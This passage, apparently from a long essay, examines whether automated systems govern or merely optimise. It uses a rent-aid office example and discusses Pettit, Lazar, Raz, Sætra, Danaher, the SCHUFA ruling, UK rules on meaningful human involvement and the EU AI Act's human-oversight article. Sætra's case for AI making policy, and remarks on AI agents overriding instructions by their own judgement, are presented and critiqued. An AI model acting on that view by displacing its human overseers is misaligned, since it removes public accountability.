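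Sparks and Jayaram accept that this is not enough for Pettit, who wants citizens to control the law as well as know it. A bank whose customers have no say over its lending algorithm, and no way to contest a refusal, has only encoded its own interests. A public system could do better if the people's representatives installed it, citizens could contest its decisions, and it gave weight only to factors that everyone could accept. Allowing appeals to a person would bring back some discretion, but Sparks and Jayaram think some of the gain would remain, because the initial decision has consequences of its own.

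This reply relies on the institutions around the system. If the director could adjust the software at will, replacing the caseworkers with it would free tenants from the moods of 40 people but leave them more exposed to the director's. Hamilton's article is about the dangers of AI, but Hamilton treats Sparks and Jayaram's argument as compatible with it because both depend on people being able to hold those behind the system to account.

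Another objection is that people can be dominated without a dominator. Sparks and Jayaram use Dorothea Gädeke's example of a gunman in a park who could overpower anyone. The park is in a sexist society whose institutions would punish him properly only for attacking a man. A woman there has a lower standing than a man whether or not a gunman ever appears. If domination is unequal standing, removing the official's will does not end it.

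Sparks and Jayaram reply that equal standing also gives a reason to automate. Equality under law requires officials to interpret rules in good faith, explain how they apply, and avoid irrelevant distinctions between people. An automated system may interpret a rule badly, but it has no purposes of its own that could lead it to act in bad faith, and its designers can restrict it to acceptable factors. Automation also doesn't create a superior class. Here they borrow a comparison from Niko Kolodny, who argues that laws inherited from the dead have an advantage over laws made by the living, since the dead can't be anyone's social superiors.

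This is more convincing about the relation between tenants and officials than about relations among tenants. Suppose the system treats several changes of address as a sign of a doubtful claim. The rule would apply to everyone and involve no malice, but it would often mark the claims of people who had fled violent homes as doubtful. Sparks and Jayaram would say that the designers should have left out that factor. But somebody first has to notice the factor and have the standing to get it removed.

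### AI agents that plan and judge

Sparks and Jayaram concede in a footnote that their claim about systems lacking a will would be false of a highly advanced AI that had something equivalent to one. In 2022 they considered such an AI remote from their concerns. A camera that fines drivers for running red lights clearly has no will, but it is harder to be sure about an AI agent that reads a tenant's file, contacts the landlord, chooses which documents to request and judges whether a broken boiler is an exceptional hardship.

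In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar offers a test for power that does not require settling what a will is. On this test, something very likely has power over a person if it can substantially affect her, could have done otherwise, and is not under anyone else's effective control. It need not be conscious or morally responsible. Lazar considers chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude fairly clear cases. This is in slight tension with Lazar's remark that relations between people and bots are, so far, relations between people, though Lazar also says that a system can be its maker's tool and exercise power itself.

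Lazar bases this view on how developers train these models. Anthropic wrote a "constitution" for Claude and had a model judge Claude's answers against it. The first version combined principles from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with some from Apple's terms of service, without ranking them. The model therefore did much of the interpreting, and users were subject to both the company's choice of principles and the model's interpretation of them.

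AI systems therefore bring back discretion, even if they have no will of their own. OpenAI encourages this deliberately in its October 2026 rules, which call for its models to use good judgement where instructions run out. That may be sensible, because a rigid rule would miss the tenant who faces eviction on Friday. But it gives up part of what Sparks and Jayaram valued, because the applicant can no longer work out the answer in advance.

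Deference might also return. To check, the office could take 200 old files, write a plain covering letter and a grateful one for each, and run both versions through the system. If 12 outcomes changed and ten of those favoured the grateful letter, tenants would have a reason to write grateful letters. The office would also have to run some identical files twice to see how often outcomes change by chance.

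Sparks and Jayaram's argument therefore remains strong for a fixed, published rule and weakens as the system is given more discretion. If an agent did have a will, its good intentions would not prevent domination on Pettit's account, just as the kind master's do not. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, suspects that this reasoning proves too much. The argument that people should not want a friendly superintelligent AI to exist, because it could interfere with them as it pleased, would apply equally to a perfectly good God. Anyone who would welcome such a God has to reject one of the premises, perhaps the premise that people should never want anything to dominate them. Luck also notes that Pettit once wondered whether only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures, or whatever" could sustain a republic free of domination.

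*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) argues that the standards of legitimacy people use for human governments apply with less force to algorithmic decision-makers, which do not seem to have the same obligations to the public. Even if that is so, the council still has those obligations, and a tenant can demand a hearing from it rather than from the software.

### Officials who can refuse

An official's will can also protect people. In The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025), the law professor Michael Livermore argues that liberal democracies depend on friction from officials, who object to instructions, demand reasons and delay what they think is wrong. This slows down tyrannical orders as well as good ones. An algorithm, he writes, will always carry out its orders.

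Suppose the council secretly tells the housing office to refuse everyone with a foreign surname. If each of the 40 caseworkers has a 10% chance of refusing and telling a newspaper, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁴⁰, or about 98.5%. If the office has automated the work and needs only four engineers to make the change, the chance falls to about 34%. Real colleagues influence one another, so these figures are only illustrative, but an order that needs fewer people's cooperation is easier to keep secret.

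Livermore uses "algocracy" more narrowly than Danaher does, for algorithms that support genuinely human institutions. When people inside an institution can no longer resist, Livermore calls the result "algoarchy". Preventing it depends on officials being able to argue with one another and with their superiors, so keeping a person in the loop is not enough if that person sits alone in a cubicle clicking "approve".

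The disagreement with Sparks and Jayaram is partly about whom to fear, since a caseworker who can ignore a cruel instruction can also ignore a fair one because he dislikes the family. Livermore discusses Albania's plan to stop corruption by having an AI system choose the winners of public contracts worth more than a billion dollars a year, and thinks it may be defensible. But the same freedom lets some officials steer contracts to relatives and others use contracts to bring new communities into political life, and a system might not tell the two apart.

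An office could try to keep caseworkers' discretion to block new rules but not their discretion to change individual results. Any five caseworkers, for example, could suspend a new rule until the council had debated it in public. This would protect tenants against secret orders without making them depend on one caseworker's goodwill. It would not help a tenant whose situation the rules didn't cover, because somebody would need authority to make an exception.

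AI systems also don't always obey. Lazar describes chatbots that decline instructions their developers consider harmful, and a housing system might refuse the order about surnames. But its refusals would depend on how a company had trained it, and a change in that training could add or remove the same refusal in every city that used the system. A system that refused because of its own judgement would also not be the machine without a will that Sparks and Jayaram had in mind.

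Sparks and Jayaram themselves feel uneasy about removing human officials. A tenant can blame a caseworker, who may feel ashamed and reconsider. The tenant can also criticise a system, but resenting it makes little sense, and its designers can often say they did not foresee her case. Sparks and Jayaram suggest that being open to blame may be part of what makes officials public servants, though they are not sure democracy needs it.

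### Rule by owners

The argument so far has mostly placed power with either the public or the system. But if a company or an official can change what the system does without answering to the public, perhaps neither governs. This was Wiener's worry about the governing machine.

Automation can let one such person affect many more cases. In a city with 10,000 applications a year and 40 caseworkers, a prejudiced caseworker handles about 250 applications. A firm that supplies the same system to 50 cities of that size affects 500,000, which is 2,000 times as many. Lazar gives the real example of COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending. Previously, a single person could influence bail decisions across many jurisdictions only through legislation or the courts. The head of the company that made COMPAS could do so by preferring one definition of fairness to another.

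Hamilton argues that technology executives already dominate users in this way, whether or not they mean any harm. When Victor Miller ran for mayor with a chatbot built on ChatGPT as the candidate, OpenAI blocked Miller's access. Many people would agree with the decision, but a company had in effect removed a candidate from an election. Hamilton also describes how Elon Musk, the owner of X, complied with the Turkish leadership's demands to censor some posts before an election. The people affected could not overrule either decision. Hamilton acknowledges research that dispels some fears that social media radicalises people, but thinks the power to influence people is objectionable even when nobody uses it.

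These cases are only a partial guide to the housing office, because a global platform can often escape national regulators, whereas the city can enforce its contract with a supplier. Maas (2025), in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, makes a closer argument about health care and public administration, which is that those who develop and deploy AI systems dominate the people affected by them, for three connected reasons. Developers and deployers make the important decisions, opaque systems make it hard to hold anyone accountable, and wider social and economic structures leave the people affected with little means to object.

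The contract matters only if the city can use it. Suppose the supplier's update raises the threshold for paying rent aid from 0.2 to 0.25. If the council must approve the change, it still governs. If the council learns of the change a year later, from a rise in evictions, the supplier has been making housing policy for that year. If only the director knew of the change and approved it, the director has been making that policy, and the elected council may have known no more about it than the tenants did.

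### Contesting the decision and changing the rule

On this view, government by a system is domination unless the people it affects can contest its decisions and help to change its rules. This criterion does not separate governing from optimising, because a system that decides about rent does both.

Tenants need both the power to correct their records and a say in how the city weighs its mistakes. A tenant whose lodger has moved out needs an appeal that corrects her recorded income, and a public vote on how to weigh wrongful refusals against wrongful payments would not help her. If the threshold is 0.5, a tenant whom the system has correctly placed at 0.35 gains nothing from an appeal that confirms the figure and applies the same threshold. She needs a way to argue that the city should count a wrongful refusal as worse than a wrongful payment.

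Elections are not enough for this, because in a city of 500,000 even 10,000 applicants could lose every vote, and some may be foreign residents who can't vote. Pettit therefore wants individuals and groups to be able to contest public decisions and to have equal influence over who makes them. Mei and Broyde go further and would let bodies such as tenant councils authorise or reject algorithmic tools in their own domains. A tenants' veto over rent aid would be hard to reconcile with equal influence, since taxpayers also have a stake. But the tenants' union could have a right to a public hearing and a reasoned answer.

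Maas argues that contestation requires more than making a system explainable or inviting people to take part voluntarily in its design. A tenant may understand exactly why the system refused her and still have nobody to appeal to. Sparks and Jayaram would allow appeals to another automated system. This could work if the second system checked the evidence independently, but a copy of the first would probably repeat the mistake.

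This criterion can give different answers from the earlier ones. The east office, whose council and staff keep control of the system, meets all the earlier criteria. But if its tenants receive no reasons and cannot appeal, they still depend on the goodwill of whoever reads the file. Another office might forbid its caseworkers to change any output, but its tenants could appeal to an independent tribunal, and its council would review the weights each year after a public hearing. Those tenants would have less to fear from the people in their office than the east office's tenants do.

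The 300 tenants with only spoken agreements are harder to protect. They never managed to apply, so they have no refusal to take to an appeals tribunal. Their best chance is that someone at the hearing, perhaps from an advice centre that has seen people give up on the form, asks the council to accept other evidence.

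## The view that better results give a system the right to decide

Hearings, appeals and reasoned answers take time and money, and a tenant might gladly give some of them up for a system that makes fewer mistakes. If the housing office now gets 500 more decisions right each year, it may seem to matter little whether the council, the caseworkers or the software made them. In its strongest form, the view is that whoever serves people best should decide. The fall in errors from 12% to 7% is then a reason to let the system decide, and there is no need to keep optimising separate from governing.

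Several prominent lawyers apply this view to judges. In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, Tasioulas describes Eugene Volokh's proposal to accept an AI judge if its opinions persuade a panel of expert lawyers at least as well as human judges' opinions do. Volokh advises us to "consider the output, not the method". Richard Susskind calls it a fallacy to assume that a machine must copy the way people do a job. Cass Sunstein adds that software can reduce noise, the unwanted variation that arises because one judge is harsher than another, or because a judge's football team lost at the weekend. The case for AI judges is stronger where courts are slow. Brazil's courts have a backlog of 100 million cases, and many of those litigants might prefer a machine's verdict to none.

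Tasioulas is sceptical, and distinguishes conforming to a rule from complying with it. A decision conforms if it matches what the rule requires, and complies if the rule guided whoever made it. Volokh thinks conformity is enough. But suppose a housing system decided applications by which advice centre had sent the applicant. Its decisions would conform to the by-law without complying with it, and they would stop conforming if the centre began helping ineligible tenants.

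### Raz's service conception

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz supplied the theory that the results-first view needs, though he was writing about governments and law. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks how anyone could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". His answer, as Owens summarises it in *What Is the Problem with Authority?*, is that letting someone else decide for you may make you more likely to do what you ought to do anyway. Raz called this the service conception because the authority serves you by helping you act on reasons you already have.

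Raz's service conception of authority has three parts, which Cyr (2019) applies to AI in government in *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority*. Under the dependence thesis, an authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people who receive them. Under the normal justification thesis, it has authority over someone who would follow those reasons better by treating its directives as binding than by working things out alone. Under the pre-emption thesis, a directive replaces some of the reasons in a person's deliberation, rather than being "just another reason to be added to the others", as Raz writes in a passage Himma quotes in *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right*.

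The housing system could pass this test with respect to the caseworkers. The by-law already gives them a reason to pay eligible tenants and refuse ineligible ones, and they would do both more often if they followed the system.

Simple arithmetic supports pre-emption, though it may sound like the least attractive part of the theory. Suppose the caseworkers and the system make their mistakes independently. Over 10,000 applications they would disagree about 1,732, and the system would be right in 1,116 of those. If the caseworkers always followed the system, the office would make 700 mistakes in applying the by-law. If they gave its answer the same weight as their own, and in effect tossed a coin whenever the two differed, the office would make 950, even though the caseworkers would have weighed more reasons.

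This changes if a caseworker can tell where the system goes wrong. If she is right in most disagreements with it about lodgers, she should overrule it in those cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) points out that a directive may pre-empt only some reasons. A manager's instruction can displace an employee's view of what would be efficient, but perhaps not the objection that the task is dangerous. Similarly, the system's answer might replace a caseworker's estimate of an income, but not her knowledge that the file belongs to a different tenant.

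The test compares the system with a particular person's judgement, so the system can have authority over one caseworker but not another. A caseworker who errs in only 5% of cases would do worse by deferring to the system, so on Raz's theory she has no duty to defer, whatever the office's average error rate.

This view is harder to apply to tenants. A refusal mostly withholds money from a tenant, and does not guide her towards anything she already had reason to do. But she may have a reason to accept a fair division of a limited fund, and people tend to judge their own claims generously. If so, she might act on that reason better by accepting the system's answers than by trusting her own opinion, even though some answers will be wrong.

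Raz also limits the test to matters where getting the right answer is more important than deciding for oneself. Most people would apply it to an income calculation but not to the choice of whom to marry. It is less clear whether the test applies to deciding which household comes first when there isn't enough money for all of them, because a city might reasonably want to make that decision itself even if the system would make it better.

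### Sætra's technocracy of AI

Sætra (2020) argues in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence* that AI systems should make policy if they become better at it than people. The first premise is that people should judge policies by their society's fundamental values, and that finding those values is the first purpose of politics. The second is that governments should adopt whichever policies do best by those values. The third is that AI is better than people at finding and carrying out such policies in certain areas, including complex economic ones. Sætra did not think AI could yet support a full technocracy, and asked readers to accept the third premise for the sake of argument. An early sign of this ability was an "AI Economist" whose tax policies raised productivity and reduced inequality in a simulation.

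Sætra then imagines a box of unknown origin. Rigorous tests show that it makes better policy than human experts for any goal people give it, and nobody can work out how. Sætra would use it, and considers five objections:

- People need to take part in politics in order to be satisfied. Sætra replies that most people take little part in making policy now, and might take more if politics were about values rather than technical detail.
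- People will not regard a government as legitimate if they take no part in it. Sætra would have them help design the algorithms, as happened with WeBuildAI, a project that made a food donation service both more efficient and fairer in participants' eyes.
- Computers should not make decisions that affect people's wellbeing. Taken literally, Sætra replies, this would rule out even the brake assistance in cars.
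- People cannot understand the system's decisions. But politicians already depend on experts whose reasoning they can't follow.
- Nobody would be accountable. Sætra suggests a human council for machine control, or holding the producers responsible.

The reply about participation is the weakest, because the objection is only a prediction about what people will consider legitimate. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) criticise writers on automated decisions for often confusing legitimacy with public acceptance.

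Sætra's conditions make the proposal less radical than its title. People must keep democratic control of society's fundamental goals, and the system must have supervision and a backup, since the COVID-19 pandemic made many models trained on normal behaviour less reliable. A council that met these conditions would still choose how to weigh wrongful refusals against wrongful payments. Someone who cared only about results would give the system that choice too if it could find a better ratio than the council. In Pondering AI's interview *The Problem of Democracy with Henrik Skaug Sætra*, Sætra said that every democracy contains some technocracy but warned against trying to "go all out".

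### Being right and being in charge

David Estlund's objection that being right does not make anyone the boss applies to Raz as well as to Plato, and Himma's title puts it more bluntly. A defender of Raz can reply that his theory gives authority only to those who help others do what they already should, not to anyone who simply knows more.

This reply doesn't fully work. Suppose a retired accountant publishes a weekly list of rent aid applicants with a verdict on each, and only 7% of the verdicts are wrong. The caseworkers would follow the by-law better if they copied the list. Yet few people would say that the accountant has a right to decide who gets rent aid, or that a caseworker who ignores the list has disobeyed anyone.

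Cyr distinguishes theoretical authority, which gives people reasons to believe something, from practical authority, which gives them reasons to act. The accountant's list is evidence that a tenant is eligible, and so is the system's output. However accurate that evidence is, it becomes a reason to pay her only because the council, which has the practical authority, has told the office to pay eligible tenants.

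Accuracy also doesn't identify a single decision-maker. If two suppliers offer systems that each make 700 mistakes, and 300 of the mistakes are the same, the systems disagree about 800 applicants. Both make fewer mistakes than the caseworkers, but they can't both have the final decision. Someone has to choose between them, and that person's right to choose can't come from the error rate.

"The right to decide" is also ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes being justified in issuing and enforcing directives from being able to impose a duty to obey them. Hobbes and Hume thought that a state that secured enough peace and public benefit could generally claim obedience, though most theorists now require more. A five-point drop in the error rate might well justify the office in using the system, but showing that a tenant whom the office wrongly refused ought to accept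 the decision would take a further argument.

### Danaher's argument from opacity

Estlund has a longer argument against epistocracy, which is rule by those who know most. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, first sets out the reasoning that Estlund wants to resist:

1. Some outcomes are better than others whatever procedure produces them, and people should judge the legitimacy of procedures by those outcomes.
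2. In any society, some people know more than others about what those outcomes are.
3. If so, procedures are more likely to be legitimate when those people have sole or predominant authority.
4. Therefore, public decisions are more likely to be legitimate when authority belongs to the people who know most.

With "an AI system" in place of "the people who know most", this is the results-first case for the housing system. Estlund rejects the conclusion because public decisions coerce people, who are owed reasons they can understand and accept, and superior knowledge may not come with such reasons. Danaher thinks the difficulty is worse with algorithms, and argues as follows:

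5. Legitimate procedures must allow people to take part in them and understand them.
6. Increasing reliance on algorithmic systems limits people's opportunities to do either.
7. Therefore, reliance on such systems threatens legitimacy.

Premise 5 rests on a mixed view of legitimacy, on which outcomes and procedures both count. If only outcomes counted, Danaher argues, a court could treat witnesses cruelly whenever that made its verdicts more accurate. If only procedures counted, a disastrous decision would be acceptable as long as everyone had been heard politely. People don't need to follow every line of a system's code, but they need more than a general description of how it decides. Rent aid applicants, for example, would need to know that the system counts several changes of address against them, not just that it refuses people who are probably ineligible.

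Danaher supports premise 6 with the example of an Amazon warehouse. An algorithm puts each item wherever there is shelf space, so very different products sit side by side. Everyone understands the purpose of the system, but workers can find items only by following a route that the software plots. Danaher expects the same to happen with public decisions because firms and agencies keep their algorithms secret, machine learning produces rules that even the programmers struggle to interpret, and each new program runs on top of many others.

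Danaher accepts that this tends to happen but is not inevitable. The housing office might find a scoring rule short enough to print on the application form. If the rule had an error rate of 8%, the office would make 100 more mistakes a year, but tenants could understand the decisions about them. The council could then decide whether to accept the extra mistakes.

Danaher considers two general responses and finds both inadequate. One is to block or dismantle such systems. This would be difficult because they are already widespread and often hard to notice. It would also lose benefits such as catching more tax evaders and, if designers can keep officials' unconscious biases out of the software, possibly treating minorities more fairly.

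The other response is to accommodate the systems while keeping people involved. Human review might do this, but reviewers can't assess a system they don't understand, and if only experts understand it, the experts become the new elite. Enhancing people's thinking with drugs or implants might help citizens keep up with the experts, though probably not with an algorithm that handles billions of data points. Letting citizens record and monitor officials would give them more data but wouldn't help them understand it. Each citizen could have a personal AI assistant, but somebody else would have to build it. In the chess teams of people and computers that Danaher cites, top players were at a disadvantage because they second-guessed the machine too often. Danaher tentatively favours combining review with enhancement, but is not optimistic.

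Sætra replies that a new system only has to improve on the present one, so if officials are already hard to understand, people lose nothing by switching to an AI system that is more efficient and no harder to understand. Danaher answers that existing opacity is a compromise people should overcome if they can. In the housing office, the strength of Sætra's argument depends largely on whether caseworkers used to give reasons. A refused tenant who could once ask a caseworker why, and now receives a form letter, has lost something even though the error rate is lower.

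### Who owes an explanation

Mikhail Volkov argues in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* that Danaher's argument is too simple, because opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of obligations to the public. If a private donor paid the rent of ten tenants without explaining the choice, the other tenants might be disappointed, but the donor would not owe them reasons. If the housing office did the same, they would have a complaint, even though the choice was no more opaque. Algorithms themselves do not seem to have such obligations, so Volkov thinks that anyone who considers rule by algorithm illegitimate needs a new explanation of why.

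One candidate is an obligation on the people who use the algorithm to govern. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that when the stakes are high, governing power must meet a publicity requirement, meaning that reasonably competent members of the community must be able to determine that whoever governs them has the authority to do so and is using it properly. Lazar imagines a town that deputises 100 litter constables through a computer system that picks them at random and keeps no record. The next day, a stranger orders you to pick up some litter you didn't drop. The stranger may be a constable, but nobody can check, so Lazar doubts that the order gives you any reason to obey.

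Lazar compares public authorisation to consent, which counts for little if people don't know what they are agreeing to and can't tell whether their consent is still in force. The duty to explain is therefore owed mainly to the whole community that gives the authorisation, and only partly to the tenant whose case it is. In *Artificial intelligence and democratic legitimacy*, Jebari and Hultin Rosenberg (2022) also argue that efficiency and accuracy are not enough for democratic legitimacy.

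Lazar wants citizens to be able to find out which rules and evidence the office used, and whether a trivial change in the data would have reversed the result. They don't need to know how a neural network works inside. Each decision should also be traceable to a public authorisation. If an engineer at the software firm chose the ratio between the two kinds of mistake, the housing office's decisions would be traceable only to that engineer.

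A common objection is that accuracy matters more than explanation. Most patients would choose a treatment that works better for unknown reasons over one that doctors can explain. Lazar replies that this argument would equally justify a wise and kindly dictator, whom people would still have good reason to overthrow. Medicine is also unusual, because researchers can test treatments in randomised trials and patients often have grounds to trust their doctors, who also want them to recover. When a judge jails a defendant because software predicts another arrest, nobody can find out what that defendant would have done if released.

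Rent aid falls between the two. Auditors can usually establish a tenant's income whether or not the office paid her, so the office could run a trial that randomly assigns 1,000 applications to the caseworkers and 1,000 to the system. A difference between 12% and 7% would be nearly four times its standard error, too large to put down to chance. But the office wants to protect its budget while the tenant wants her rent paid, so she has less reason to trust the office than to trust her doctor. Auditors also have no independent fact against which to check judgements such as "exceptional hardship".

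Such a trial would go some way towards meeting Raz's condition that people must be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate, a condition Placani examines in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. If the trial were published, caseworkers could form a reliable belief that the system does better than they do, even if nobody understood why. The trial would not meet Lazar's requirement, because it wouldn't show who had chosen the ratio or whether anyone had authorised that person to choose it.

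In *Legitimacy and automated decisions*, Chomanski (2022) finds moral limits to government by algorithms that neither officials nor the public understand, but also good reasons for governments to use algorithms as decision support. The housing office could act on both findings by using the system's eligibility estimates and holding officials accountable for the decisions. However, those officials might stop reading the files, as the supervisor did.

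### Disagreement about the ends

Sætra and Danaher could agree about who chose the housing system's ratio, who can overrule its answers and how hard it would be to remove, and still disagree about whether it should be making the decisions. Their dispute is about who ought to decide, and the error rate is relevant to that. But if the boundary between optimising and governing depends on who actually decides, neither the error rate nor Raz's theory helps to locate it.

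People who judge by results still have a practical reason to care who decides. Under Raz's test, a system whose authority rests on its performance keeps that authority only while it performs well enough. If rents rise and the system's error rate climbs to 13%, the caseworkers, whose error rate is 12%, no longer have a reason to defer to it. The office can act on this only if someone notices the change and the caseworkers are still there to take over. A city that cared only about results would therefore pay for audits, overrides and a way to return decisions to the caseworkers, but only as insurance against the system getting worse.

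Raz's test is hardest to apply when people disagree about the ends. Suppose the treasurer counts a wrongful refusal and a wrongful payment as equally bad, while the tenants' union counts a wrongful refusal as 12 times as bad. If the system makes far fewer wrongful payments than the caseworkers but 50 more wrongful refusals, it can pass the test by the treasurer's weighting and fail it by the union's.

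Raz could say that the test concerns the reasons people really have, so at least one side is mistaken. That may be true, but it doesn't help a council that has to act before anyone has shown which side is wrong. A defender of Raz could add that even people who disagree have a reason to want one settled answer. This is a good argument for letting some authority fix the ratio, but a vote, a coin toss or the accidents of a system's training could all do that. A vote at least gives the treasurer and the union's members an equal say. Tucker would delegate a goal to insulated officials only where the public broadly agrees on it, and Raz's test seems most useful in the same cases.

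The disagreement affects only some applicants. The office should pay those whose probability of being eligible is above 0.5 under the treasurer's ratio, or above about 0.08 under the union's. Suppose 1,500 of the 10,000 applicants fall between the two thresholds. The other 8,500 get the same answer either way, and the treasurer and the union both have reason to want the most accurate estimates for them, wherever those come from. The council must settle the ratio before the office can decide the remaining 1,500.

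## Whether a right to override counts when it is rarely used

Suppose the housing office's caseworkers can change any decision before the letter goes out, and in one year they change 500 of the 10,000. If whoever can override the system governs, the caseworkers are still in charge. If real authority matters more, the answer depends on whether they read the other 9,500 files and agreed with the system or clicked "approve" without reading them. European courts and regulators have had to take a position on this, because an applicant's rights can depend on whether a person or a machine made the decision.

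### The SCHUFA ruling

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly agreed. An organisation could try to avoid the restriction by having an employee sign every output. Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining automated decision-making* that European data protection authorities ruled this out in 2017 guidelines, which require a reviewer to do more than "a token review".

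In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a harder case, in which the reviewer worked for a different company. SCHUFA is a German firm that estimates how likely people are to repay loans and passes the scores to lenders. After it supplied negative information about a woman known as OQ, a lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a rough account of its method, but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It also said that it only provided information and its customers made the decisions.

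The court did not accept this. The German court that referred the case had found that when a score is too low, banks refuse the loan in almost all cases. The judges held that when a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, producing the score is itself an automated decision. They also reasoned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score to OQ, and the lender could not, because lenders generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates scores.

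Lenders were always free to ignore a low score but hardly ever did, so the score still determined the decision. This is a serious problem for the view that a right to override is enough.

However, the ruling rests on how often lenders followed low scores, not on why they did. A bank that investigated every low-scoring applicant and kept agreeing with SCHUFA would produce the same figures as a bank that looked only at the score. Nathan Genicot points out in *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) that the same score can be a decision when one bank relies on it alone, and only evidence when another bank weighs it with other things. SCHUFA has to tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, so it would need to know in advance how each bank would use the score. Genicot suggests treating credit scores as decisions in every case, which would be easier to apply but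 would mean no longer trying to find out who really decides.

A lot of money can depend on whether a decision counts as automated. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the Dutch regulator found that Uber's software automatically deactivated drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022 over suspected fraud or poor customer reviews. Uber has stopped the practice and is appealing against the fine. Other companies now have a strong reason to put a person at the end of such a process, whether or not that person changes any decisions.

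### Meaningful human involvement in British law

Since 5 February 2026, Britain's relaxed version of the European rule has let organisations make significant decisions by automated means, with tighter limits where the decision uses sensitive data such as health records. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) explains that, in return, organisations must tell people about such decisions, hear their side, let them challenge the outcome and have a member of staff step in if they ask. These safeguards apply only if there was "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". An office that persuades the regulator that its caseworkers are meaningfully involved therefore owes applicants fewer specific rights than an office that admits the machine decides.

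The regulator is the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). In the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from March on automated decision-making (ADM), meaningful involvement requires a person who

- reviews the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome,
- is able to influence that outcome,
- has the discretion and authority to change it,
- has enough training to understand the system's logic and limitations, and
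- takes the relevant data into account.

The person has to do this for every decision before the organisation applies it, and the organisation should record what the person did. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because nobody looks at the remaining cases. If the housing office's supervisor signs every file but reads only one in ten, about 9,000 of the year's decisions are solely automated under this test.

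The ICO also says that designing or building a system does not by itself count as meaningful human involvement, since it happens long before any decision about a particular person. But when someone sets a simple rule and a machine applies it, the ICO treats the decision as made by whoever set the rule. Its example is a shop that chooses which payment cards to accept.

Rent aid shows how close these two positions are. If the council limits aid to households with incomes below $30,000 and software compares each income with that figure, the council has made the decision. If the council instead sets a threshold of 0.2 and the system estimates each applicant's probability of being eligible, the council has again set a rule in advance. But the estimate evaluates personal information, so the system's output is itself a decision, and the council would not count as involved in it just because it set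 the objective. For individual cases, the draft therefore conflicts with the view that whoever sets the goal governs, except where the goal leaves nothing to evaluate.

None of the criteria sets a minimum number of overrides. In one of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee who is often late, and an HR manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement, and presumably still would if the manager agreed with every flag. This seems right, because attendance records are rarely wrong. But without a minimum, a regulator has to judge the quality of a review from training certificates, job descriptions and records, which an office can produce without anyone thinking hard about a case.

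The statutory test is already in force, but the criteria in the draft guidance may still change. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on the draft on 29 May, and *AdTech 3.0* (ICO, 2026), published on 13 November, still described the guidance as "forthcoming".

Organisations tend to think well of how they review AI outputs. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites a survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they check its outputs and only 2% reported no oversight. The ICO got a different impression when it spoke to 30 employers about recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. It concluded that many employers using automated recruitment were "likely relying on solely automated decisions", as quoted in Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. The survey covered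 all uses of AI and the interviews covered only hiring, so both findings can be true. But an employer who does not realise that the software is making the decisions would probably say in a survey that somebody checks them.

### The duty to inquire

An older requirement in English public law may be more useful here, because it concerns what an official knew rather than what the official was allowed to do. In the *Tameside* case of 1976, a newly elected council wanted to keep its selective grammar schools, which the previous council had agreed to replace. The new council had little time to choose pupils for them, and teachers were threatening not to help. The education secretary thought the plan unreasonable and ordered the council to go back to the previous council's scheme. Lord Diplock held that a minister must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed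 to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could manage without their help.

Huq argues that the same duty applies to an official who relies on an AI recommendation. The official should inquire into the facts of the case and whether the system is suitable and reliable, and the inquiry should be more thorough the more the decision depends on the system.

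Suppose the housing system refuses 4,000 of the 10,000 applicants, and that 650 of those refusals are wrong, along with 50 of the payments. Its overall error rate is 7%, but 16% of its refusals are wrong, compared with less than 1% of its payments. An official who signs refusals knowing only the 7% figure is badly informed about the decisions that do the most harm. On Huq's argument, she might fail in her duty even if she had full authority to change them. Another official who studied these figures and had staff recheck every refusal could satisfy the duty without ever overruling the system herself.

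The duty is not very demanding in practice. Courts mostly let the public body decide how much to find out, and intervene only if no reasonable body could have thought it knew enough. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this is strict enough when AI contributes significantly to a decision. Huq thinks the existing standard is strict enough, because an official who relies heavily on a system needs information about its reliability to make a rational decision. Huq's argument is about how judges should extend the case law, and they may not accept it.

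### The right to disregard an output

European legislators have made the override a design requirement. Under the AI Act, as set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, suppliers must build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limitations, stop it, and "disregard, override or reverse" any output. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations.

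Article 14 is therefore mostly about what people are able to do. A system could have a well-designed override button that nobody ever presses, and it is unclear whether that would amount to effective oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that such requirements are particularly difficult to turn into tests. It is hard to define when oversight is effective, or when an overseer has recognised automation bias.

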